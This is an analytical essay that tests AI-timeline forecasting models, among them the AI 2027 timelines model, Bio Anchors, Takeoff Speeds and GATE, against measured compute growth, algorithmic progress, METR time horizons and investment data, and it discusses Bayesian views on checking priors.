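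Measurements from 2026 test the forecast over a longer period. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of 63 minutes at 80% success and 14.5 hours at 50%. These figures are approximate because in March METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. Without any speedup, about 38% of exponential draws and 34% of superexponential draws give an 80% horizon of 63 minutes or less by February 2026. The 63-minute estimate is therefore slightly below the middle of the forecast and unsurprising.

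By November, METR estimated that systems such as GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of about a work week. If their 80% horizon is 4 to 14 times shorter, as it was for earlier systems, it is 3 to 10 hours. In September 2026, 18 months after the start, the median exponential curve is at 4 hours and the median superexponential curve is at 7. Both values fall within that range, so the inputs for the first year and a half have held up well, but the data do not favor either branch.

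### What the forecasters conceded and rejected

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Besides the errors in the speedup and the graph, it accepted several points about how it had presented the forecast:

- The "exponential" branch is superexponential in calendar time once AI speeds up research, and the text now says that the label applies before automation.
- One argument for superexponential growth pointed the other way. Companies had been releasing systems sooner after training them, which makes progress look faster than it is, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.
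- The document did not make clear how much it relied on intuition, so it now carries a disclaimer.

The forecasters also agreed "to some extent" that the model understated its uncertainty. They rejected the criticism that it was too complicated for so few data points. They argued that if they left out an effect such as AI's help with research, they would just have to adjust for it by intuition afterward.

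They were not persuaded that fixing the starting horizon at 15 minutes was a serious problem either. Their view is reasonable, since an error of a factor of two in the starting horizon shifts the forecast by one doubling, or about 4.5 months, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the doubling time.

The forecasters generally defend their work by arguing that decisions such as whether to go to law school depend on when advanced AI arrives, whether or not anyone models it, and that modeling combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal wants strong theory or a good match with existing data before people base decisions on a model, and thinks this one had neither. The harm from a flawed model depends on how much people trust it, and a public record of its errors helps them judge how much to trust it. After the forecasters addressed the problems that titotal and another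 critic, Peter Johnson, had raised, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

The main disagreement is over superexponential growth. titotal thought 40% or more was far too much weight for one particular curve, while the forecasters concluded that they should have given it more than 45%. They argue that an AI better than people at every task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. Because an exponential curve never reaches infinity, they say growth must become superexponential at some point.

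They also argue that long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that can do a 100-year task needs few new skills to do a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires a lot of separate knowledge.

titotal expects the opposite for language models, because the internet has many more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur can get through a week-long job by following instructions, but a year-long job takes someone with experience. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers some support for the forecasters. It argues that doublings are already getting easier on software tasks whose results are easy to check, because an AI that can recognize its mistakes can keep fixing them. It also finds that poor judgment still limits AI on many other kinds of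 work, so the argument may not extend to everything a superhuman coder has to do.

Past data cannot test Lifland's expectation that progress will speed up substantially only once horizons reach weeks or months, because METR's horizons before 2025 are all in seconds and minutes. The April model nevertheless applied the 10% rule from the first doubling. When Lifland estimated the relative difficulty of different doublings without looking at what his answers implied, he found the rule too aggressive for short horizons compared with long ones. A backcast therefore tests the speedup at short horizons, which Lifland only half believes in.

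### The model that replaced it

Lifland revised the April model in May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared. The update made the 10% rate uncertain, gave superexponential growth a 25% chance of starting immediately, and made a later start more likely as horizons grew. The largest change, allowing for diminishing returns, delayed the time-horizon method's median by 13 months. In the original, AI that doubled the speed of research would permanently double the growth of software efficiency. In the update, each doubling of the total research effort to date brings the same amount of progress, so a constant speedup gradually loses its effect.

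The AI Futures Model of December 2025 went further. With median inputs, the old time-horizon method gives a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth is superexponential and September 2028 if it is exponential. The new model gives December 2031, which is three to five years later. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
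| New input values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Research limited by computing power for experiments | 1 year |

The two years in the first row come from diminishing returns and lower multipliers in the period before a superhuman coder. The interpolation error accounts for about half of the reduction in multipliers. Only 0.6 years of the total came from new measurements, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old median inputs implied. Nearly all of the rest came from errors and omissions that the forecasters could have found in April.

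The new model measures progress in effective compute, which plays the same role as the April model's 2024-months. In the median case, each doubling needs 8% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the one before. In AXRP's August 2026 interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gave superexponential growth a probability of about 90%, with a wide range for its strength. Part of that range is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth.

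This time the forecasters compared the curve with past data and used the comparison to choose an input. They rejected a much stronger effect, in which each doubling needs 30% less than the one before, partly because it backcast poorly. Lifland told AXRP that they give the past only a little weight, because their belief in eventual superexponential growth does not depend on it. He said they base the rate mainly on intuitions about how hard each doubling is.

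Giving even a little weight to METR's series up to 2025 means that a good match with it is no longer independent evidence for the new model. Measurements made since December 2025 are a better test, particularly those for tasks that take people weeks, where Lifland expects doubling times to get noticeably shorter.

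## Compute growth and spending in Bio Anchors, Takeoff Speeds and GATE

Bio Anchors, Takeoff Speeds and GATE model computing power and spending, which have longer records than time horizons do. Bio Anchors was close on the size of training runs in 2025 but far too low on algorithmic progress. Takeoff Speeds was too low on both, and data available when it came out showed most of the error. Under GATE's default settings, AI spending in 2025 is about a quarter of world output, roughly a hundred times the actual amount.

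None of the builders published a prior predictive check, but anyone can multiply their inputs together and compare the result with the record.

### The growth rates behind the forecasts

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the doubling and halving times that Cotra used for most of the growth inputs in Bio Anchors. In the model, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys 1.3 times as much each year. Every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the comparison with the brain, better algorithms halve the computation that a transformative AI needs, so efficiency grows by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 a year. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending then doubles every two years until it approaches 1% of the largest economy's output.

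In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), spending growth slows sharply after 2025, to 1.4× a year. Cotra estimated that training AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays the video game StarCraft II, cost about $1 million. If the largest run still cost that much in 2020, spending had to grow 4× a year to reach $1 billion in 2025. If secret runs already cost eight times as much, the top of Cotra's range, spending had to grow only 2.6× a year.

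Takeoff Speeds calculates spending growth from three annual rates. World output grows 3%, the share of it that goes to computing chips grows 19%, and the share of those chips used for training grows 55%. Multiplied together, these rates give spending growth of 1.9× a year. For software, research inputs grow 18% a year, and each doubling of inputs brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so efficiency grows about 1.2× a year.

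The table also shows how superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, answered similar questions in a 2022 tournament. The last column has the estimates John Crox used to update Davidson's model in February 2025, and the total that Astral Codex Ten took from his work.

| Yearly growth | Bio Anchors to 2025 | Bio Anchors after 2025 | Takeoff Speeds | Superforecasters | Record as of early 2025 |
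|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 2.6× to 4× | 1.4× | 1.9× | 1.1× | 2.5× |
| Price-performance | 1.3× | 1.3× | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.35× to 1.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2× to 1.4× | 1.2× to 1.4× | 1.2× | 1.5× | 3× |
| Effective compute | 4× to 7× | 2.3× to 2.6× | 2.5× | 2× | 10.7× to 12× |

All the forecasts of effective compute are too low, and the Bio Anchors forecast for the years before 2025 is the closest. The superforecasters made their predictions two years after Cotra but did worse on spending. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, a level that Epoch AI estimates had been passed by 2023.

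### Why the published comparisons disagree

Astral Codex Ten writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, but that it grew 10.7×. Crox's figures are 2.5× expected and about 12× actual.

The two measured figures differ because Astral Codex Ten puts the growth of physical compute at 3.6× a year and Crox puts it at 4× to 5×. Both put algorithmic improvement at 3× a year.

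The expected figures differ because Crox's 2.5× comes from the settings of Takeoff Speeds alone, while the 3.6× is supposed to cover both models. No single rate fits Bio Anchors, though, because its projected growth is much faster before 2025 than after. Astral Codex Ten also gives 3.6× as the measured growth of physical compute, so one of the two 3.6× figures may be a mistake. The match could also be a coincidence, since an expected total of 3.6× divided by 1.3× for algorithms leaves a plausible 2.8× for physical compute.

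The measurements mostly cover 2020 to 2025, so they should be compared with the faster, earlier rate in Bio Anchors. The shortfall is then a factor of 1.4 to 2.5 a year, nearly all of it from algorithms, which compounds to a factor of about 6 to 100 over five years.

Bio Anchors forecast physical compute very accurately. AlphaStar's training run used about 10²³ operations and cost about $1 million, so a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations. Five years of Cotra's price trend raises that to 4 × 10¹⁷, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. Grok 4, released that year, had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The forecast was close partly because two errors canceled out. The most expensive runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars instead of $1 billion, but each dollar bought more computation than Cotra had assumed.

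When Cotra revised the hardware input in 2022, the match disappeared. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental prices Cotra had used, and developers were getting about half of the chips' peak speed instead of a third. Together, these reasonable corrections raised the 2025 figure to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. A $1 billion run would then have used almost eight times the training compute of Grok 4. Cotra also became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion by 2025, but spending would have had to fall to about $130 million to restore the match. A forecaster who corrects one input should recalculate the observables that depend on it.

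### How far the dates move

Crox made two changes to Takeoff Speeds and reported the effect of each on the date when AI could automate the whole economy.

| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original values | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox's headline of about 2030 is a mean over scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035.

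Only the first change replaces judgments with measurements. The second starts from an estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which Crox admits is hard to ground in data. In Davidson's model, 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than 1% automation. If existing systems are already at 2.5%, full automation needs about 2 × 10³² operations with 2022 algorithms, whereas Davidson assumed 10³⁶.

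Astral Codex Ten says that the model gives 2030 when Crox recalculates it with Epoch AI's numbers. The measured rates account for about half of that shift, although Astral Codex Ten credits them with all of it. The rates alone bring the date forward by five or six years, and the lower requirement alone brings it forward by eight. These effects overlap because each order of magnitude cut from the requirement saves fewer years when growth is fast.

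The updated model also implies, oddly, that AI automates about 20% of research tasks in 2025. Crox attributes this jump to the shape of the curve relating compute to automation. In Crox's central scenario, which is separate from the model, developers train the leading systems of 2027 in data centers that cost about $10 billion to build. Crox later agreed that the data centers would very likely cost more. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

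### What a check on publication day could have found

A tester in the summer of 2020 had two useful records, one for compute and one for algorithms, but the compute record would have misled them. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, an influential 2018 OpenAI post estimated that the compute used in the largest runs was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about 10× a year. Bio Anchors implied that physical compute would grow 3.5× to 5× a year up to 2025, so the tester would have reported a conflict and perhaps advised Cotra to assume faster growth. A later analysis with more data found a doubling time of about six months, or 4× a year, which is within the range Bio Anchors implied.

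The second record came from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which was Cotra's main source on algorithms. They retrained image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The 2019 system needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Extending Cotra's halving times back over the same seven years gives an improvement of only 4 to 11 times.

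Bio Anchors would clearly have failed this check, but Cotra had seen the data and deliberately departed from it. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Cotra argues that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark such as image recognition, but can't directly reduce the cost of a transformative AI that hasn't been trained yet. Such an AI might also depend on separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra expected many readers to disagree with the adjustment and wrote that algorithmic progress had received the least time of the model's four main components.

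The adjustment turned out to be in the wrong direction. Later research found that the measured rate of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, while frontier systems had more room to improve.

The forecast would still have been too low if Bio Anchors had copied the historical trend. Hernandez and Brown found a halving every 16 months, or 1.7× a year. On a logarithmic scale, moving from 1.3× to 1.7× closes about a third of the distance to 3×. Cotra also cited a halving time of 13 months for software that solves scheduling and planning problems, and halving times of 13 to 36 months across six fields in an older survey. The fastest of these rates is 1.9× a year. Cotra therefore could not have detected most of the error in Bio Anchors from the data it cited.

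The low growth rate in Takeoff Speeds is harder to excuse. When Davidson published the report in 2023, the six-month doubling time for compute was already available, and Epoch AI had estimated in December 2022 that better algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months, a gain of 2.5× a year. Together, these imply that effective compute grew about 10× a year, four times the rate in Davidson's model.

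A forecaster may still expect growth to slow, because spending cannot multiply forever. Cotra assumed a slowdown would begin in 2025, after a run costing $1 billion. Takeoff Speeds applies its slow rate from its start in 2022, when the largest runs cost only tens of millions of dollars and companies could easily afford more. In that model, growth in physical compute then falls to about 1.25× a year around 2029, when the share of chips used for training reaches its 10% cap.

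### Growth rates without ranges

Cotra described the compute requirement with a distribution spanning many orders of magnitude, but assumed a single path each for prices, spending and algorithmic progress. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objected in February 2022 that uncertainty about these inputs is missing from the final distribution of dates. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, similarly thought the model was overconfident because its growth rates were "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time".

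Using single values for inputs also makes a prior predictive check nearly useless for measuring surprise. Every draw gives the same training run for 2025, so the tail probability can only be 0 or 1, and a forecast that misses by 5% fails as completely as one that misses by a factor of 100. The tester can report the size of the error but not whether it should have surprised the forecaster. The compute requirement is the only input with a spread, and there is almost no record to compare it with.

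The superforecasters' answers partly show how wide the missing spread is. With their median inputs and Cotra's compute requirement, the chance that the necessary compute is affordable by 2050 falls from 46% to 20%, and the median date for transformative AI moves from 2050 to about 2090. The chance by 2050 is 32% with their most aggressive inputs and 7% with their most conservative. Most of the difference from Cotra comes from the inputs for spending growth and the price of computation.

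Adding ranges would have helped less than Hobbhahn's criticism suggests. If Cotra had used a lognormal prior with the survey's halving times of 13 to 36 months as its 80% interval, the median halving time would have been about 22 months. The forecast would have looked properly uncertain when it was published. But progress then ran at 3× a year, which means a halving time of 7.6 months, and the prior would have given only a 0.4% chance of anything that fast.

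That conclusion depends on the 3× figure, which is uncertain. At 1.8× a year, the low end of the estimates from 2025, the same prior gives an unremarkable probability of about 14%. A tester should therefore account for measurement error in algorithmic progress before concluding that a forecast of it failed.

### Compute levels that AI has already reached

Some draws from Cotra's original distribution implied that transformative AI should have existed by 2020. The clearest cases came from the Lifetime Anchor, which compares the computation needed for training with the computation a person's brain performs while they grow up. Part of its distribution was below the amount of computation developers had already used to train AlphaStar.

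Cotra's answer was to compare the model with what had happened and remove the draws that conflicted with it. If 10²³ operations were enough, some company would probably have built such a system, or at least one with a massive economic impact. Since AlphaStar cost only about $1 million, companies could also have afforded much larger runs if they had expected a profit. Cotra therefore kept only part of the probability at each level, according to this rule:

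- below 10²³ operations: none
- from 10²³ to 10²⁷: the share (log₁₀ *C* − 23) ÷ 4, where *C* is the number of operations
- above 10²⁷: all of it

At 10²⁵ operations, for example, half of the original probability remains. The rule removed about 30% of the Lifetime Anchor's probability and about 10% of the probability for the Short Horizon hypothesis, in which a brain-sized network learns from tasks that give feedback within seconds or minutes. The other four hypotheses each lost less than 5%. Cotra also counted this loss as evidence against a hypothesis, and gave the Lifetime Anchor a weight of only 5%.

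With Cotra's final weights, the rule removed between 3.5% and 7% of the total probability. So the original model gave at most a 7% chance that a run the size of AlphaStar's would have been enough. A tail probability would not have flagged a problem that small, but removing the draws was still right because they were impossible.

The same rule would remove much more today. Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods if algorithms improved 3× a year for five years. The world economy is not growing by 15% a year, the forecasting tournament's threshold for transformative AI, so the rule would remove more than half of the Lifetime Anchor, whose median was about 10²⁸. If the zone of partial evidence still covered four orders of magnitude, it would now extend to 10³³ and include the median of the Short Horizon hypothesis, about 10³¹.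 A narrower zone would be fairer, because companies now spend much closer to what they can afford.

Faster algorithmic progress makes the dates in Bio Anchors earlier because every compute requirement is met sooner. But it also shows that the lowest requirements were wrong, which makes the dates later. A forecaster who enters the measured rate of progress without repeating Cotra's correction will get dates that are too early.

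Takeoff Speeds has the reverse problem, because it puts the first useful automation too far away. Its program calculates the compute for each level of automation from two inputs, the requirement for full automation and the gap between that and 20%. Davidson's best guesses, 10³⁶ and a factor of 10,000, give these thresholds:

| Share of tasks AI could automate | Effective compute, 2022 algorithms |
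|---|---|
| Above 0% | 10³⁰ |
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 20% | 10³² |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ |

Crox puts the effective compute of late-2024 systems at about 10²⁷, so in the model AI automates nothing until it has a thousand times that much. Zero was still a fair approximation of the automated share of tasks across the whole economy in 2024, and Davidson reasonably judged in 2023 that AI could not yet automate even 1% of tasks. Zero looks wrong for software and AI research, though nobody has reliably measured the share there.

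The formula also wrongly lowers the compute requirement for the easiest tasks when a forecaster raises it for the hardest ones and leaves the requirement for 20% automation unchanged. If the requirement for the hardest tasks rises a thousandfold, the threshold for 5% automation falls from 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹, and the surge of investment that early automation sets off arrives about two and a half years sooner. A tester who looked only at the date of full automation would miss this.

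### The investment that GATE calls optimal

GATE needs a different test, because its imaginary planner decides how much to spend.

According to the March 2025 announcement of *GATE*, the model's planner, with default inputs, immediately invests 20% of world output in AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. The announcement describes this as unrealistic. Three months later, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output.

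The announcement equates 10% of world output with about 50 times investment at the time, which implies that actual spending was around $200 billion a year. The planner's $25 trillion for 2025 is about 120 times that. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI has since approached $1 trillion a year, still only about a twenty-fifth of the planner's figure.

The planner spends so much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that automated all their tasks would capture much of that. Even a huge investment therefore pays off if it brings automation forward by a few years.

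Potlogea and Ho tried to explain the gap with two optional additions to the model. The first assumes that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research and so invest less. It barely changed the model's predicted investment in 2025. The second assumes that investors see a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks. With both additions, predicted investment fell to about 15% of world output, or $16 trillion.

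They also suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, doubt that robots will be cheap enough for physical work, or follow convention. The model may also be wrong, they suggest, in ways investors can see. They conclude that it is "not entirely clear" why the difference is so large, but that the result should still move people somewhat toward thinking the world invests too little in AI.

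That last step is hard to accept, because a gap of two orders of magnitude between the planner's ideal and real behavior in the model's first year is at least as good a reason to doubt the model as to conclude that people are making a mistake. GATE also fails on economic growth. Its default settings have the world economy growing 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Both results probably have the same cause, since heavy early investment produces the early growth.

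Epoch AI says in GATE's documentation that the model's results are conditional on its assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts. Epoch AI therefore can't fairly be accused of predicting $25 trillion, but the disclaimer does not justify conclusions about the real economy that depend on how much people invest. Epoch AI also warns that the program sometimes fails to find the best plan, so a tester who gets a surprising result should change the inputs slightly and check whether the result persists.

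GATE has few other outputs that can be compared with data. Because a single planner makes every decision, the model produces no wages, prices or interest rates, and the *GATE* paper acknowledges that these could have helped to test it. Market prices would be especially useful because they reflect expectations, so they could reveal a conflict between the model and the data years before the automation arrives.

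A tester who wants a spread of results from GATE also has to draw the inputs carefully. The paper lists a range and a default for each input but does not attach probabilities to the ranges, and some inputs depend on others. The productivity of hardware research, for example, has a default of 0.192 and a range from 0.001 to 1,000. The builders calculated the default so that hardware would start out improving by 27.5% a year. With the other inputs unchanged, a value of 1,000 would raise that rate to more than 140,000% a year, and 0.001 would lower it to 0.14%.

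The range for productivity is that wide because the right value depends on the other inputs. One of these describes how much harder progress becomes as hardware improves. Its default is 0.0769, and it can go up to 1. Raising it to 1 without recalculating productivity cuts the growth of hardware efficiency by a factor of more than 10¹⁶. Independent draws from the published ranges would therefore fail almost any check because of the tester's sampling method. The right procedure is to draw the other inputs first and then set productivity to match the measured growth rate.

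### Extending AI revenue

A forecast with only one growth rate needs no simulation to reveal what it implies. When the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, it also described a simpler method, which extends the revenue of the leading AI companies until it makes up most of the world economy. Revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1× a year, so:

years to $100 trillion = ln(5,000) ÷ ln(4.1) = 6.0

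That puts the date around the end of 2031. About six months earlier, the companies' revenue would equal what all the world's workers earn today. In the first half of 2032 it would exceed the output of the world economy, if that output grows as the IMF projects. Revenue can exceed output because companies also sell to one another, but their revenue growth has to slow at around that point.

The forecasters acknowledge that the method is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector leveled off, but they give it some weight because AI could in principle do any kind of work. If revenue grows more slowly, at 3× a year, it still reaches $100 trillion in late 2033, less than two years later.

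Bio Anchors caps spending on a training run at 1% of the largest economy's output. Readers can calculate the limit this sets and judge whether it is plausible. Without the cap, spending that doubled every two years from $1 billion in 2025 would reach absurd levels within the period the model covers, passing $100 trillion in about 2058.

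## What passing or failing a check shows

The AI 2027 timelines model, Bio Anchors, Takeoff Speeds and GATE all failed at least one comparison with the record. A reader who hears this may want to ignore their forecasts altogether, but a failed check doesn't justify that by itself. A critic also has to show that:

1. the tester worked out correctly what the inputs imply
2. the record is accurate
3. the past is a guide to the years that the forecast covers
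4. the faulty part of the model has a large effect on the forecast

A defender of the forecast can attack any of these. Philosophers call this general problem the Quine–Duhem thesis. A theory predicts measurements only when combined with other assumptions, such as how the instruments work, so when a prediction fails, the theory's supporters can always blame those assumptions instead. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2011) gives the usual answer, which is to find separate evidence about each assumption to locate the fault.

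### Defending a forecast that failed

A model may fail a check because its code doesn't match what the forecaster believes. When titotal ran the AI 2027 code backward, the poor results came largely from a programming error, not from the inputs that Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen. The results therefore count much less against their beliefs, but they still count against their published dates, because the same faulty code produced them.

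titotal's backcast plotted only the curves for median inputs, so it didn't test whether the measurements fell inside the model's 80% range. titotal assumed that most of them would, but objected that real data shouldn't be "an edge case of your model". By the usual standard, a model passes if its 80% range contains the data, though it's fair to want a closer match with data the forecasters had already seen.

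A model may also fail a check because the historical record is noisy. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* calls METR's series "a single noisily measured trend" that joins three benchmarks with different properties. However, Lifland and Jurkovic used the same series to choose their doubling time, one of the model's most important inputs. If the series is too noisy to test the model, it is also too noisy for that purpose. Noise in METR's data also can't account for the research multiplier of 0.40 that the code implied for the past, since that value was impossible whatever METR had measured.

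The failure of November 2026 depends much more on the record. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace. On a logarithmic scale, that gives a speedup of 2^0.8, or 1.7×, which Lifland and colleagues found so surprising. But the same calculation turns METR's range of 1.3× to 3× into 1.2× to 2.4×, and a speedup of 1.2× would have been much less surprising under the model.

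Sometimes an accurate record of the past is a poor guide to the future. The exponential branch of the AI 2027 model missed GPT-3 badly because its horizons doubled every 4.5 months instead of every seven. Changing the doubling time to seven months in response would have made the forecast worse. The predicted 80% horizon for September 2026 would have fallen from 4 hours to about an hour and a half, when the best systems probably had horizons of 3 to 10 hours.

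A forecaster who sets the past aside still needs other evidence. Lifland and Jurkovic had a faster trend from 2024 onward, possibly caused by companies starting to train AI to act as agents. If a forecast lacks evidence like that, it rests on theory alone, and readers should judge it that way.

A model can be wrong about something that hardly matters. Gelman and Shalizi point out that enough data will reveal departures from any model, so a useful test looks for errors that would undermine a particular conclusion. Repairing a fault and rerunning the model shows directly how much the fault matters. For the AI 2027 model, repairing the interpolation error moved the median by nine months, and all the repairs together moved it by 27 months. By contrast, changing the ceiling that titotal objected to in the fitted RE-Bench curve could not have changed the simulated dates, because the program never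 used the curve.

### Whether data can refute a prior

Some statisticians object to testing priors at all. They hold that a prior describes what a person believed before seeing the data, and that later data cannot change what the person believed then.

Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of this school, held that adopting a prior implies a willingness to bet small sums at its odds, according to *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017). *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) describes "compelling arguments" from de Finetti and Leonard Savage that Bayesian updating is the only coherent way to revise personal beliefs. Roughly, a person with coherent beliefs is never committed to a set of bets that is certain to lose. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) explains that changing a prior after seeing the data violates coherence, and that within this school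 one cannot reject a model for disagreeing with observations.

A forecaster who gives an event a 4% chance and then sees it happen has not necessarily made a mistake, because one in 25 such events should happen. To call the prior wrong, a critic needs an alternative that made the event more likely. But a forecaster who took that alternative seriously should already have given it some probability in the prior. The statistician Mark Schervish, whom Gelman and Shalizi quote, concludes that tests of a model without an alternative "have no role to play in the Bayesian framework".

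In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues did roughly what a strict subjectivist would recommend. They kept their model and its priors, and discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" was February 2027. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

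Box used the prior predictive distribution to criticize the whole model, including the prior. Gelman and Shalizi later also held that the data can test the prior, which they treat as a model assumption that doesn't have to represent anyone's beliefs. They say they have more than once met Bayesian statisticians who had no interest in checking a model's fit because they considered models subjective by definition.

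Their main argument is that updating can only move probability among the possibilities a prior already includes. In the April 2025 version of the AI 2027 model, for example, every superexponential draw shortened the doubling time by the same 10%, so no measurement could have moved that figure to 5% or 15%. If every possibility in the model is wrong, updating settles on those closest to the data, which can still be badly wrong about the quantity that matters. Most statisticians know their models are false, so they do not really give them the 100% probability that updating assumes.

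*Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) also objects that if people could state their beliefs perfectly, they could look at the data and write down their new beliefs without a formula. They need the formula because they can't do this reliably, so there is little reason to trust them to write down a perfect prior.

In the worked example on compute and spending, when one growth rate applied to all ten years, a single training run cost more than the world's entire output in 29.5% of the draws. By de Finetti's standard, a forecaster with this prior should be willing to pay $29 for a ticket that pays $100 if that happens. Nobody would buy the ticket, so the prior does not express what the forecaster believes, and even a strict subjectivist should want it changed. Both schools can therefore accept a check against what the forecaster already knows. They disagree only about whether new data can justify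 rejecting a prior.

It can also be unclear whether the forecaster has a belief to express. *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) argues that if modelers can't find a sensible way to choose a prior for an input, they probably don't understand what the input does. The time horizon required for an Automated Coder looks like such an input. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it's unclear which value corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite value does. *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (Ritov, 2025) argues that priors representing real beliefs are not feasible in models with extremely many inputs. This matters less for AI forecasting models, which usually have a few dozen inputs at most.

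Gelman and Shalizi's view is more useful for published forecasts. A forecaster can defend any prior that fails a check as an honest and coherent belief, but that gives readers no reason to share the belief.

### Why a pass is weak evidence

A good fit is weaker evidence for a model if a false model could easily have fit equally well. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if it would probably have exposed an error had there been one, and Gelman and Shalizi apply this idea to model checking.

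A vague prior makes a test much less severe. In the worked example, the 90% range for yearly growth in training compute was 1.7× to 8.5×. Suppose another forecaster also uses a lognormal prior but gives a 90% range of 1× to 100×. The table shows the share of draws that would reach each of three possible growth rates.

| Recorded growth | Prior of 1.7× to 8.5× | Prior of 1× to 100× |
|---|---|---|
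| 1.2× a year | 99% | 94% |
| 5× a year | 29% | 69% |
| 50× a year | Less than 0.001% | 13% |

The measured rate is 5×, and both priors pass. But the narrow prior would have failed at 1.2× and at 50×, while the vague one would have passed at both. The result also supports the narrow prior more, because that prior put nearly three times as much probability close to 5×. The tail probability doesn't show this difference.

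The vague prior does fail a check against what is possible. In half of its draws, compute grows at least tenfold a year, or 100,000-fold in five years. A single training run would cost trillions of dollars by then, even if chips keep improving at their recent rate.

A precise model can also pass too easily, because very different curves can fit the same past data. In June 2025, titotal drew six curves through METR's data and read off when each would reach the time horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required for a superhuman coder.

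| Curve | Assumption | Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential | Each doubling takes 10% less time, and AI speeds up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| New normal | The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Growth speeds up gradually, as in the whole series | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
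| METR's trend | The average growth since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these and did not consider them equally likely. Some of them fit only if the reader accepts a reason for ignoring part of the data. The hyperexponential curve, for instance, leaves out the earliest systems on the grounds that their horizons were too short to be meaningful.

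Later measurements have ruled out some of the curves. In the two fastest, AI could do 1.5-month tasks by mid-2026, which did not happen, and METR's trend is now well below the measurements. But if horizons double every 3.5 months, the "new normal" curve reaches about 9 hours by September 2026 and the "last gasp" curve reaches about 5. Both are within the likely range of 3 to 10 hours, so 18 months of new data are not enough to distinguish a curve that reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 2027 from one that never does.

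The Bayesian reanalysis that disputes METR's 80% horizons reached a similar result more formally. It fitted four curves to the growth of AI ability, using systems released up to December 2025: a straight line (which means exponential growth in time horizons), a quadratic, a power law, and a curve that levels off. All four predicted the successes and failures on METR's tasks equally well, with an average squared error of about 0.067, compared with 0.25 for guessing 50% every time. Yet the leveling-off curve almost never reaches one-month tasks, while the other three eventually do. A METR researcher suggested that older systems, back to 2019, would favor the straight line or a slightly curved power law, but adding them barely changed the scores.

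That comparison was not a very severe test. It left out one observation at a time, so the model could still be fitted to other results from the same period and never had to extrapolate. In its study of acceleration, Epoch AI instead predicted later systems from earlier ones, which is closer to a forecaster's task, and did find that some curves performed better than others.

Agreement between forecasting methods can also be misleading. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that three ways of setting the requirement for an Automated Coder, based on time horizons, coding speedup, and revenue, gave surprisingly similar dates. It called this a "somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness. But all three relied on the same model of how AI progress speeds up, so they could agree even if that model was wrong. Less than three months later, METR's estimate of the speedup suggested that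 the model was wrong.

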